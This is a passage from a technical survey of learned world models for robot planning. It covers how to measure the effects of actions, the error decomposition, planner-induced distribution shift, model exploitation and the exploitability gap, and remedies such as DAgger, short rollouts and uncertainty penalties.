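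Poor coverage can also make a model ignore actions altogether. Suppose a robot's position changes according to $s'=s+a$, and an expert always moves halfway to zero, so that $a=-0.5s$. Every logged step then satisfies $s'=0.5s$. Three models fit this log without error:

| Model | Prediction for $s=4$, $a=-2$ (in the log) | Prediction for $s=4$, $a=0$ (not in the log) |
|---|---|---|
| $s'=s+a$ (correct) | 2 | 4 |
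| $s'=0.5s$ (ignores the action) | 2 | 2 |
| $s'=-a$ (reverses its effect) | 2 | 0 |

If the expert's actions varied a little, the correct model would fit the log only slightly better. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* derives error bounds for this situation. When actions vary little in a given state, a model can predict the logged behaviour accurately and still be far off about the effects of other actions. The theory assumes linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and observations that reveal the full latent state, so it covers simpler cases than most robots face.

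Yu and colleagues consider simulators and many tabletop robots favourable cases. The software records each command, and the history contains everything the controller used to choose that command. Such a log has no hidden common cause, although it may still lack some actions.

Videos of people are a harder case because they contain no record of actions, so developers use another learned model to infer the actions from the images. Yu and colleagues argue that the effect of an action is then generally not identifiable, even if researchers can reset the environment, because errors in the inferred actions mix with errors in the predictions. A good result is therefore evidence about the whole pipeline rather than the world model alone.

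The same problem arises when testers turn generated videos into robot commands, as in *RoboWM-Bench* (2026). In some videos, the gripper appeared to reach its target, but the arm in the image was slightly distorted. The joint angles recovered from the video put the real arm's gripper in a different place.

### Measuring the effect of an action

When the logs are not enough, someone has to carry out the actions and compare the results with the model's predictions. Yu and colleagues define the *interventional prediction error* as

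$$\text{IPE}=\mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim Q}\Big[d\big(\Phi(\hat\tau),\Phi(\tau)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat\tau$ is the model's rollout of the action sequence $a$ from the history $h$, and $\tau$ is what happens when the agent executes $a$. The function $\Phi$ extracts the features that matter for the task, such as the position of an object or whether a grasp succeeded, and $d$ measures the distance between the features of $\hat\tau$ and those of $\tau$. The tester chooses the set $Q$ of situations and actions, so $Q$ can include actions that are rare in the log.

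A companion measure compares two actions, $a$ and $a'$, from the same history:

$$\Delta=d\big(\Phi(\tau^{a}),\Phi(\tau^{a'})\big),\qquad \hat\Delta=d\big(\Phi(\hat\tau^{a}),\Phi(\hat\tau^{a'})\big).$$

The first quantity is the size of the real difference between the outcomes, and the second is the size of the predicted difference. Across pairs of actions, a good model's predicted differences should match the real ones in size and order. On their ladder of evaluations, Yu and colleagues treat this kind of test as the first to provide evidence relevant to decisions.

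They illustrate it with a hypothetical video model that shows a smooth "default" grasp whatever command the gripper receives. Suppose closing the gripper lifts a cup 10 cm and leaving it open doesn't lift it. If 95% of the logged commands are to close, a model that always predicts 10 cm has an average error of only 0.5 cm on the log. If $Q$ contains both commands equally often, the model's average error is 5 cm, and it predicts a difference of 0 cm between the two commands' effects instead of 10 cm.

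The size of the difference is not enough by itself, since a model that swaps the two outcomes also predicts a difference of 10 cm. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, use a measure that takes direction into account. They change an action slightly, compute the resulting change in the real state, $\delta$, and the predicted change, $\hat\delta$, and report $\|\hat\delta-\delta\|/\|\delta\|$. Here is how the measures compare if we apply all of them to the cup:

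| Model | Predicted lift, closed / open | IPE | Size of predicted difference | Gaggar and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default grasp | 10 / 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped outcomes | 0 / 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Constant offset | 13 / 3 | 3 | 10 | 0 |

The constant offset disappears from the last column because subtracting one prediction from the other cancels it.

Gaggar and colleagues used their measure to compare training data. They kept the encoder of a trained TD-MPC-family model fixed and retrained only the part that predicts the next latent state, using a different 100,000-step dataset for each version. One dataset came from an expert policy, another from the same policy with random noise added to its actions, and another from a uniform sweep of the workspace. They tested every version on the same 50 trajectories for each of two simulated tasks.

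Models trained on the expert and noisy datasets made similar errors in the predicted state. But the model trained on noisy actions predicted the effects of changed actions more accurately than the expert-trained model, by about 16% in cube pushing and 48% in peg insertion. This fits the $s'=s+a$ example, since noise breaks the fixed link between state and action. The uniform sweep gave the worst results on both measures, so variety alone was not enough. Gaggar and colleagues did not test whether the better model also led to better plans, which they describe as an open question. Their measure requires restarting from exactly the same state, so it currently works only in simulation.

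### Splitting the error

The same subtraction underlies the split by Min and colleagues mentioned earlier, which is exact for squared error. Take $K$ candidate actions from one starting state. Let $z_j$ be the real outcome of candidate $j$ and $p_j$ the predicted one, with averages $\bar z$ and $\bar p$ over all the candidates. Then

$$\frac1K\sum_j\|p_j-z_j\|^2=\underbrace{\|\bar p-\bar z\|^2}_{\text{shared}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_j\big\|(p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)\big\|^2}_{\text{differences}}.$$

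The shared part is the error in the average outcome, and the rest is the error in how each candidate differs from that average. The cross term is zero because deviations from an average add up to zero.

Suppose one action leads to an outcome of 0 and another to an outcome of 2, for an average of 1. An *offset model* predicts 5 and 7, and a *flipped model* predicts 1.2 and 0.8.

| | Offset model | Flipped model |
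|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5 and 7 | 1.2 and 0.8 |
| Shared error | $(6-1)^2=25$ | $(1-1)^2=0$ |
| Error in the differences | 0 | $1.2^2=1.44$ |
| Total squared error | 25 | 1.44 |
| Best action if higher is better | Correct | Wrong |
| Best action if closest to 2 is better | Wrong | Wrong |

If higher outcomes are better, the offset model picks the right action despite having 17 times the error. But if the goal is to get as close as possible to 2, it picks the wrong action too. It predicts that the action that really leads to 0 will miss the goal by 3 and that the action that really leads to 2 will miss by 5, so the first looks better.

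Unlike a constant added to every *score*, a constant added to every predicted *outcome* can change a ranking. With squared distance to a goal as the cost, the shared error changes the gap in cost between candidates $i$ and $j$ by

$$2\,(\bar p-\bar z)\cdot(p_i-p_j).$$

For the offset model this is $2\times5\times(5-7)=-20$, which turns a true gap of 4 into −16 and reverses the ranking. In a latent space with many dimensions, the shared error may instead be perpendicular to all the differences between candidates. It then doesn't affect the ranking, however large it is.

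### Which part matters for choosing actions

Either part can cause a wrong choice, so Min and colleagues tested which mattered more in trained models. They used four model families (PLDM, PreJEPA, DINO-WM and DreamerV3) on four simulated tasks: pushing a block into position (PushT), moving between two rooms (TwoRoom), reaching with a jointed arm (Reacher) and moving a cube (Cube). Each task had 256 starting states, each with 300 candidate action sequences.

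For each candidate, the researchers restored the same starting state, executed the actions and encoded the real result. They then corrected the model's predictions in two ways. One correction replaced the part shared across candidates with the true average and kept the predicted differences between candidates. The other replaced those differences with the true ones and kept the shared error. They measured how well the resulting scores ranked the candidates by real distance to the goal, and how close the 30 top-ranked candidates actually came to it.

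The shared part made up most of the error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, including the 6 mentioned earlier in which correcting the differences gave better results on both measures. No combination showed a clear advantage for correcting the shared part, although many comparisons were inconclusive.

In an earlier run with 64 starts per task, for example, correcting the shared part of DINO-WM's error on Reacher removed 92% of the squared error but left the rank correlation with real distance at about 0.63. Correcting the differences removed only 8% of the squared error but raised the correlation to 0.84.

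This comparison favours the differences in one respect, because correcting them requires the true deviation of all 300 candidates, while correcting the shared part requires only one true average. The result shows which errors hurt the ranking, but not which would be easier to fix through training.

The size of each part depends on the set of candidates as well as the model. The 300 sequences came from the last round of a planner's search, when the candidates were already similar. When Min and colleagues instead used four actions that varied more, the part of the error that differed between candidates accounted for most of the total in 15 of 16 combinations.

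A separate experiment with LeWorldModel gave the opposite result, so neither part of the error is a reliable target in every setting. The researchers executed the average of the 30 top-ranked action sequences. On PushT and Reacher, correcting the shared part of the error led to better outcomes than correcting the differences. The comparison was inconclusive on the other two tasks. The experiments used different models, starting states and ways of scoring the result, so it is unclear what caused the reversal.

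On Cube, even the encoded *real* outcomes gave a useless ranking, with correlations close to zero. Better predictions would not fix this, because the problem is measuring progress as a distance between encoded images.

### When the error falls but planning gets worse

In an extreme case, Min and colleagues removed the penalty that stops LeWorldModel, a latent model, from encoding every image alike. Prediction error fell more than ten-thousandfold, but planning success also fell on every task.

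Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, ran a similar test by training a model on prediction error alone. They also measured how often random actions succeed:

| Success rate | PushT | TwoRoom | Reacher | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty (Min and colleagues) | 92% | 88% | 56% | 74% |
| Without the penalty (Min and colleagues) | 2% | 40% | 18% | 48% |
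| Prediction error alone (Wang, Gao and colleagues) | 2% | 37% | 11% | 44% |
| Random actions (Wang, Gao and colleagues) | 3% | 30% | 14% | 43% |

The two groups used different test conditions, and most of Min and colleagues' figures here come from only 50 episodes. Still, in both sets of results, the models without a penalty performed about the same as random actions.

Squared error can also reward a milder version of the same fault in healthy models. Let $g$ be the size of the predicted differences between actions relative to the true ones, and let $c$ measure how well their directions agree, from 1 for perfect agreement to 0 for none. The error in the differences, relative to their true size, is

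$$1+g^2-2gc.$$

With $c=0.5$, predicted differences of the correct size ($g=1$) give an error of 1, the same as predicting no differences. Halving them reduces the error to 0.75 but doesn't make their directions more accurate. When an action's effect is uncertain, a model can therefore lower its loss by making its predictions depend less on the action.

Min and colleagues found that further training with squared error on PushT shrank the predicted differences at a horizon of 20 steps from 0.71 to 0.25 of their true size, with no clear change in their direction.

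The researchers then tried to train better responses into LeWorldModel, using six training objectives on four tasks with three random seeds each, for 72 runs. Some objectives improved the predicted differences. On Reacher, one reduced their error by 8.4% compared with ordinary training of the same length, but when a planner used that model, success changed by −2.3 percentage points (margin of error −8.1 to +3.5). The researchers tested two of the new objectives in closed loop on all four tasks, and none of the eight comparisons with ordinary training showed a clear gain. The margins of error are wide enough that the study could have missed improvements of a few points, so it leaves open whether better responses help.

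### Weak and wrong responses to actions

Several papers from autumn 2026 report that models trained on recorded behaviour respond too little to the actions they receive. One explanation is that they can often guess the next image without the action, because a moving arm usually keeps moving and an expert usually does the same thing in the same place.

*AnyGoal* (2026) tests this by replacing the recorded action with others from a fixed set and measuring how much the prediction changes. Models trained on data with a stronger bias towards the expert's goal were less sensitive to the action. In the peg-insertion data, for example, the expert carries the peg towards the hole after grasping it, so a model can predict the peg's movement from the grasp alone. Low sensitivity isn't always a mistake, because some actions have little effect.

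*Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) addresses that objection by testing only action changes with clearly visible effects. The experimenters restarted a simulator from the same point with a different action and kept the third of cases in which the image changed most. The model's predictions still responded weakly to the new action. They changed much more when the experimenters instead shifted the encoded starting state in a random direction, by as much as the new action had shifted the real outcome.

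They also trained pairs of models, one with the action as an input and one without it. Which model had the lower ten-step prediction error depended on the random seed. Four seeds are limited evidence, but the result suggests that ordinary prediction error can fail to show whether a model receives the actions at all.

A world model can even predict the recorded outcome more accurately from a wrong action than from the action that produced it. Wang, Gao and colleagues held the current state and the recorded next state fixed and searched for a nearby action with a lower prediction error than the recorded one. They found such actions in all four of their environments, but executing these actions in the simulator gave results further from the recorded state. If that state had been the goal, the planner would have scored the worse action as better.

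Their training method, Action-Consequence Alignment, tries to prevent this:

1. For each recorded step, take one gradient step from the recorded action towards a nearby action with a lower prediction error.
2. Compare the average error for these alternatives with the average error for the recorded actions.
3. Add a penalty to the loss if the alternatives have the lower average.

Adding this penalty to LeWorldModel raised success on Reacher from 67% to 72% and on PushT from 81% to 83.2%. The largest gain was on a stricter version of TwoRoom, where success rose from 82% to 95.8% with a different model, SMWM, which also learns to infer the action from two successive states. Success rose in every reported comparison, but each figure comes from a single trained model with five runs of the planner. The smaller gains could therefore reflect chance variation in training, and Min and colleagues' study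 could not resolve differences that small.

Other evidence shows that trained models do not ignore actions. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) gave three latent models the correct action, no action or a reversed action while keeping the real outcome the same. Reversed actions raised the prediction error in all three. Min and colleagues hid the actions or shuffled them between examples, and the error rose in all 20 combinations of model and task. In the weakest case, it rose by 20% with hidden actions and 34% with shuffled ones.

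These tests show that the models use the action, but not that they use it correctly. On TwoRoom, DINO-WM predicted differences of almost exactly the right size, but their agreement in direction with the real differences was only 0.29. Its error in the differences was 1.5 times that of a model that doesn't respond to the action. PLDM reached an agreement of 0.97 on the same task, so such errors are avoidable.

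### Missed grasps shown as successes

Video models for robots can follow an action accurately and still get its consequence wrong. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of seven video models with real recordings. Each model received the first image of a recording, along with either the exact commands the robot arm then carried out or the movements the human hand then made. In one fruit-picking example, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the generated video shows a successful grasp.

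The benchmark has 335 recordings, most of them about two minutes long, of picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening or closing drawers. In the human-operated recordings, about 40% of attempts fail, so a model that always shows success would get many results wrong. The researchers also included failed or clumsy attempts, about 20% of the total, in the training data they collected for one of the robots.

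At the end of each attempt, a vision-language model checks the generated image against statements about the real result, such as whether the gripper is holding the cup. Other scores measure whether the arm and the objects are in the right places. Duan and colleagues asked 119 people to compare pairs of videos, and the people agreed with the benchmark's scores 88–93% of the time.

All the models placed the arm or hand more accurately than the objects it handled. On one robot, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the objects, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. One video scored 80.8 for the positions of an arm and a drawer together but 0 for the result, because it showed the drawer still open after the robot had closed it.

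The best model on that robot, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 73.5 for positions over full recordings but 60.3 for results. These scores average over successes and failures, so they don't give the share of missed grasps that appear as successes. But *RoboWM-Bench* describes the same kind of error in a generated video, where the fingers touch an object without gripping it and the object rises anyway.

A planner that relies on such a video would rate a bad grasp as highly as a good one. Predicting outcomes for a planner may also be harder than predicting them on this benchmark, because the recorded commands are not pure interventions. An operator who sees a grasp fail will reach for the fruit again, so the later commands contain a clue about whether the first grasp worked. The action sequences a planner invents contain no such clues.

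## Distribution shift caused by the planner

A planner that improves on the logged policy leads the agent into situations that are rare or missing in the log. The model can then fail even if the log contains no hidden causes.

### How planning changes the data

The shift comes about in four steps:

1. A policy $\mu$ collects the log. It produces each state-action pair with some frequency $d^\mu(s,a)$, which is its *state-action distribution*.
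2. Training fits the model to the log, so each pair counts in proportion to $d^\mu$.
3. The planner searches the model for a policy $\hat\pi$ with a higher predicted return.
4. The agent follows $\hat\pi$ in the real environment and produces pairs with frequency $d^{\hat\pi}$. Errors now count in proportion to $d^{\hat\pi}$.

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) illustrates this shift with a simulated helicopter. A model fitted to flights near the desired path predicts well there. The controller computed from the model then takes the helicopter into other regions, where the model is inaccurate, and flies it badly.

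Let $\text{err}(s,a)$ be the model's error on one pair. The average error under the new policy is

$$\sum d^{\hat\pi}\,\text{err}=\sum d^{\mu}\,\frac{d^{\hat\pi}}{d^{\mu}}\,\text{err}\;\le\; C_{\hat\pi}\sum d^{\mu}\,\text{err},$$

where the sums run over all pairs and $C_{\hat\pi}$ is the largest ratio $d^{\hat\pi}/d^{\mu}$. Take the earlier cart whose model lacks a wall. Suppose random driving puts the cart against the wall in one step out of 1,000, and the model is wrong only on those steps. Its error on the log is 0.1%. If the planner's policy leaves the cart stuck at the wall for half of all steps, the ratio is 500 and the error is 50%. If the log contains no contact with the wall at all, the logged error is zero and the ratio is infinite, so the log puts no limit on the new error.

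Ross and Bagnell turn this into a bound on regret. Compared with any other policy $\pi'$,

$$\text{regret}\le \epsilon_{\text{plan}}+\frac{C_{\hat\pi}+C_{\pi'}}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the amount by which the planner's policy falls short of $\pi'$ inside the model, and $R$ is the range of one-step costs. The model's average error on the log is $\epsilon$, measured as the sum of absolute differences between predicted and true probabilities. With $\gamma=0.9$, $R=1$, $\epsilon=0.001$ and a perfect planner, the bound is 0.09 if both ratios are 1. If $C_{\hat\pi}$ is 500 and the other ratio is still 1, the bound is 22.5, although the total discounted costs of two policies can differ by at most 10. Ross and Bagnell construct cases that reach the bound, so better analysis alone cannot tighten it.

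The ratio $C_{\pi'}$ is unavoidable, because no method can guarantee matching a policy that mostly visits state-action pairs with little data. The ratio $C_{\hat\pi}$ comes from the planner, and nobody knows it in advance because it depends on the policy that planning will produce. A log that covers all state-action pairs equally limits this ratio, but only to 10,000 when there are 1,000 states and 10 actions.

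The planner itself can make the ratio large. Where data are scarce, the model may greatly underestimate costs, and a planner that minimises predicted cost will then choose policies that visit those regions.

### Exploitation as selection of favourable errors

*Model exploitation* is a planner's choice of actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. It doesn't require a model that is too optimistic on average. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans with exactly the same true value. The model's estimate for each plan contains an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error:

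| Plans compared | Average error over all plans | Average error of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 3.85 |

The model is equally accurate in every row, and only the amount of search differs. Real plans overlap, so their errors are correlated, and 1,000 similar plans behave like a smaller number of independent ones. But a planner that keeps drawing new plans near the highest-scoring ones can find a large error that random sampling would miss.

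So far the selection does no harm, because all the plans are equally good. It becomes harmful when the model's errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose there are 10 familiar plans, each worth 1, and 1,000 unfamiliar plans, each worth 0. The errors in the model's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the familiar plans and 1 for the unfamiliar ones. On average, the highest estimate is about 1.15 among the familiar plans and about 3.24 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner almost always picks an unfamiliar plan and gets 0 instead of 1.

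*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that some wrong rankings are almost unavoidable. If a small change to a policy raises its return in the model but lowers it in reality, the model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. If no such change exists, all policies rank the same in the model as in reality, unless every policy has the same value in one of the two. The proof requires a set of policies that includes some policy and all small variations of it. The sets of nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies both meet this requirement, so restricting the planner to either doesn't help.

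The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions. It leaves open whether a planner will find the wrong rankings and how much they matter, so the paper also bounds their size. Suppose the model's total variation error is at most $e$ for every state and action, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Call a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ if the model prefers one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ while in reality the other is better by more than $\varepsilon$. No such reversal exists if

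$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}<\sqrt{\varepsilon/e}.$$

The left side is the effective number of steps the planner looks ahead. With $e=0.01$, reversals larger than 1 are impossible for plans of up to about ten steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, or about 100 steps, even the paper's exact formula rules out only reversals larger than 49.7. The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's bound, which gives the same figure, and both require the error to be small everywhere.

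### The exploitability gap

The *exploitability gap* measures how much the model overrates the policy that the planner chose:

$$\text{gap}=\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi),$$

where $\hat J$ is the return the model predicts and $J$ is the return the policy really obtains. Yu and colleagues, who propose reporting it, found almost no recent work on generative world models that does so. In the example with 100 equal plans, the gap averages 2.5. For model A at the depot with 1% heavy loads, the predicted pay is 10 per trip and the real pay is 8.90, so the gap is 1.10.

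The gap differs from regret, which is zero in the example with equal plans. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy. The planner preferred $\hat\pi$, so $\hat J(\hat\pi)\ge\hat J(\pi^*)$, and therefore

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{best policy underrated}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{exploitability gap}}.$$

Regret occurs only if at least one of these two errors is present. If the model's errors average zero for every policy, the first term averages zero, because the best policy does not depend on the model's errors. The gap does not average zero, because the planner chose $\hat\pi$ partly because of the model's error on that policy. For model A, the first term is exactly zero, and the regret of 1.06 comes from the gap.

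A small gap between predicted and actual return is evidence that the planner isn't exploiting the model's errors, but the plan can still be bad. If the model wrongly predicts that the best route is closed, the planner takes another route and earns exactly the return the model predicted for it.

### MuZero's model on unfamiliar policies

Training a model on values does not remove the problem. MuZero's training loss covers only the values of the policy that collected the data, so the model's accuracy on other policies has to be measured. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured it on three deterministic tasks: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander (landing a small spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout, and saved each agent at several points in training. They defined error as the difference between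 the predicted and real discounted reward over a fixed number of steps.

The model was accurate only over short horizons, even for the agent's own behaviour. Its error started close to zero and grew steadily up to the longest horizon used in training, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The model is therefore not exactly value equivalent even for the policy that produced its data.

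To test the model on other behaviour, He and colleagues ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two tasks, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The model's error increased as the sequences became less likely, in all three tasks and throughout training.

No sensible agent would choose many of those sequences, so the researchers also tested each model on policies from other stages of the same agent's training. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later, better policies, which are the ones a planner would need to find. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much. The paper only plots these errors, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

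A further experiment tested how this affects planning. MuZero's search normally follows a *policy prior*, a network trained to predict which moves the search will favour. The researchers replaced it with a prior that gives every move equal probability. They also replaced the learned value estimates at the end of each search path with random rollouts in the model, so that the result would depend on the model itself. Without the learned prior, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the true rules.

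With the prior restored, planning beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the true rules did. In Breakout, it did not improve on the prior. Measurements in Cart Pole suggest that the prior helps by keeping the search near the agent's usual moves, where the model's value errors were smaller. The prior therefore limits policy shift as well as saving computation, but it also limits how far planning can improve the policy.

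These results concern the original training loss. He et al. caution against applying them to later systems that add other losses, such as TD-MPC's latent prediction error.

### Collecting data from the current policy

The most direct remedy is to collect data where the planner's policies go. Ross and Bagnell adapt DAgger, a method from imitation learning:

1. Plan with the current model to obtain a policy.
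2. Collect new steps, half of them by running that policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's flights.
3. Refit the model to all the data so far, and repeat.

Half of each round's data comes from the current policy, so no state-action pair can be more than twice as common under that policy as in the round's data. The ratio $C_{\hat\pi}$ therefore drops out of the regret bound, and only $C_{\pi'}$ remains. Each model is fitted before its own policy collects data, so the guarantee applies to the average over many rounds. The guarantee also requires a fitting method whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight.

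The model then needs low error only on the situations that the exploration source and the policies planned with it produce. If the planner solves its problem well, the method either finds a good policy or shows that no available model fits the collected data.

The exploration data help with the other source of regret, policies that the model underrates. If the model wrongly predicts that a manoeuvre will fail, the agent never tries it, so data from its own flights cannot correct the mistake. In the helicopter experiments, an earlier method that used expert data only in the first round soon stopped improving.

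Ross and Bagnell tested hovering with and without a control delay, using three sources of exploration data. Their method learned to hover with all three, while fitting a model once to data from a fixed source worked with only one of the three in each test. Their method eventually hovered better than the expert, whose controller relied on a model accurate only near the hovering position.

The method requires the agent to carry out flawed policies to discover their flaws, a drawback that is easy to miss in a simulator. *SAFER* (2026), a study of planning for autonomous driving, points out that exploring in a car means failing. Its alternative is to stage the failures offline, have an expert annotate them, and then refit the model on the states that the planner actually reaches.

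The guarantee also depends on the planner through $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$. *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* shows that DAgger can perform poorly with a sub-optimal planner, and near-optimal planners are rare for complex problems.

### Shortening the rollouts

Another remedy is to limit how far a policy can get from the recorded data while it runs in the model. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called MBPO, which starts from a recorded state, runs the current policy in the model for $k$ steps, and trains the policy on those simulated steps. A learned value function estimates the reward after that. The model only has to be accurate within $k$ steps of a recorded state, although it must still correctly predict the effects of the new policy's actions.

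"When to Trust Your Model" only partly supports short rollouts in its theory, which bounds the gap between a policy's real return and the return estimated with the model. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards up to 1 and a total variation error of 0.01 under the new policy, model error adds 198 to the bound for full rollouts and $2k$ for rollouts of $k$ steps. But the short rollouts start from states that an older policy visited, so the bound has a separate term for the difference between the two policies. If they differ by a total variation of 0.01 in each state, that term is also about 198 for $k=1$. Under the most pessimistic assumption about how model error grows as the policy changes, the bound is best at $k=0$, which means not using the model.

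Janner and colleagues therefore measured how errors grow by training a model on one policy's data and testing it on later policies without retraining. The error rose as the policies moved away from the original, but more slowly when the model had more training data. With a realistic growth rate instead of the worst case, a small positive $k$ can give the best bound.

Experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, gave these results:

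| Rollout length | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 step | Kept much of the benefit of using a model |
| Rising from 1 to 15 steps during training | Best |
| 200 steps | Worse than shorter rollouts, although the model was still fairly accurate |
| 500 steps | Too inaccurate for effective learning |

On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million. The Hopper model's predicted returns for a trained policy were also close to the real ones. Across tasks, the models tended to predict returns that were too low, whereas exploitation would produce predictions that were too high. MBPO also used an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on different samples of the data, and kept collecting fresh data, so the good results come from the combination and not from short rollouts alone.

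With short rollouts, only the value function accounts for later dangers, and it can be wrong about unfamiliar states. The best rollout length also depends on the state, because the model is more accurate in some states than in others. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO to adapt the length of each rollout to the model's estimated uncertainty.

### Penalties for uncertainty

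Some agents have to learn from a fixed log and cannot collect more data. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, deal with this by lowering the predicted reward wherever the model may be wrong:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. As in the derivation of the simulation lemma, with rewards between 0 and 1, a total variation error of $u$ in one step can change the return by at most $\gamma u/(1-\gamma)$. If $\lambda=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and $u$ is never smaller than the true error, each penalty is at least as large as the change in return that the error can cause. The penalised return is then at most the real return for every policy, and the exploitability gap cannot be positive.

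The guarantee holds even if the model is badly wrong in many places, provided that the error estimate $u$ is large there. But a penalty large enough for the guarantee severely restricts planning. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda$ is 99, and an estimated error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward at each step, which is almost the largest possible reward. In practice, Yu, Thomas and colleagues estimate the error from the model's predicted variance. This estimate is not guaranteed to be at least as large as the true error, so the practical method does not inherit the guarantee.

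*MOReL* (2020) uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, and any unknown pair leads to HALT, an inescapable state with a negative reward. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, a pair counts as unknown when the predictions of an ensemble differ by more than a set amount. Kearns and Singh used a similar inescapable state in 2002, but their agent could explore the unknown states. MOPO's gradual penalty allows a policy to take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, which MOReL's threshold rules out.

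In the example with 10 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar plans, subtracting a penalty of three standard deviations from each score leaves the best familiar plan at about 0.85 and the best unfamiliar one at about 0.24, so the planner makes the right choice roughly 94% of the time. If the uncertainty estimate is the same for all plans, the penalty doesn't change their ranking and the planner still picks an unfamiliar plan.

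A cautious planner can also miss good plans. An unfamiliar plan that really is worth 3 would score about 0 after the penalty and usually lose to a familiar plan worth 1. *SAFER* argues that ensembles, short rollouts and penalties all give up any improvement that lies beyond the model's data. That may be acceptable for a robot that could damage itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies from fixed logs for real robots.

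### When uncertainty estimates fail

Ensembles measure disagreement between models, but models trained on the same log can agree on a wrong answer. In the earlier example of the driver who avoided the icy bridge, every model in an ensemble would predict a pay of 10 for the bridge, so the penalty would be zero. A robot that took the bridge every day would lose 12 per trip, which makes the exploitability gap 22. The bridge is the most familiar action in the log, and neither a penalty nor a shorter rollout would discourage the robot from taking it. Data from the robot's own trips would expose the error, but only after the bridge had collapsed on some of them.

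An uncertainty estimate can also measure the wrong thing for the task. Zhaohui Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested this with a simulated robot that crosses a 10-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot senses distances with lidar and doesn't observe the full state. The planner compares 50 plans of ten steps each and prefers those that end near the goal. Wang added different penalties to the planner's score while keeping the model and planner the same, and counted collisions over 200 episodes per setting:

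| Penalty based on | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within the ensemble | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor trained on past episodes | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest predicted lidar distance | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The robot collided more often with a penalty for disagreement between the models. Wang found a correlation of only 0.108 between disagreement and closeness to a collision. The models disagreed where the next state was hard to predict, for example where data were sparse, while collisions happened at the edges of obstacles. The penalty steers the robot towards predictable places, which can be close to an obstacle in a narrow corridor.

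This is weaker evidence against MOPO than it seems. Without the uncertainty penalty, the planner's score was only the distance to the goal, so it did nothing to discourage collisions. The experiment therefore tested uncertainty as a substitute for a missing collision penalty, whereas MOPO uses it to correct a reward that already describes the task. The rise from 26% to 34% is also small enough that chance could explain part of it. Wang limits the conclusion to partially observed settings with hard constraints, and notes that uncertainty penalties work better where the agent sees the full state and the dynamics are smooth.

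The problem is still open in 2026. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) reports that policies still exploit errors in learned models and then perform poorly on real systems. It still relies on uncertainty, but uses it in a more targeted way. *RENEW* (2026) tries to repair exploited models with preference data, which does not depend on the model's estimate of its own errors.

Wang recommends checking any proposed penalty against recorded outcomes before a planner uses it, and rejecting it if the correlation is below 0.3. A penalty meant to prevent exploitation should be checked against the model's error in predicted return. The check should include plans the planner chose, because a penalty that works on the logged data may fail on those plans.

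## Distribution shift caused by changes in the environment or task

A planner that keeps to well-recorded actions can still end up outside the training data if the environment or the task changes. For example, if the robot at the depot uses a camera, the paint on the bridge can fade, which changes the images but not the effects of the robot's actions. The bridge can also wear out, which does change those effects. Or the task can change because the depot starts rewarding something new.

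| What changes | Prediction error on new data | True values of the actions | The model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Usually rises | Stay the same | Goes wrong if the encoder misreads the scene |
| Dynamics | Rises only where the agent meets the change | Can change | Goes wrong if a different action is now best |
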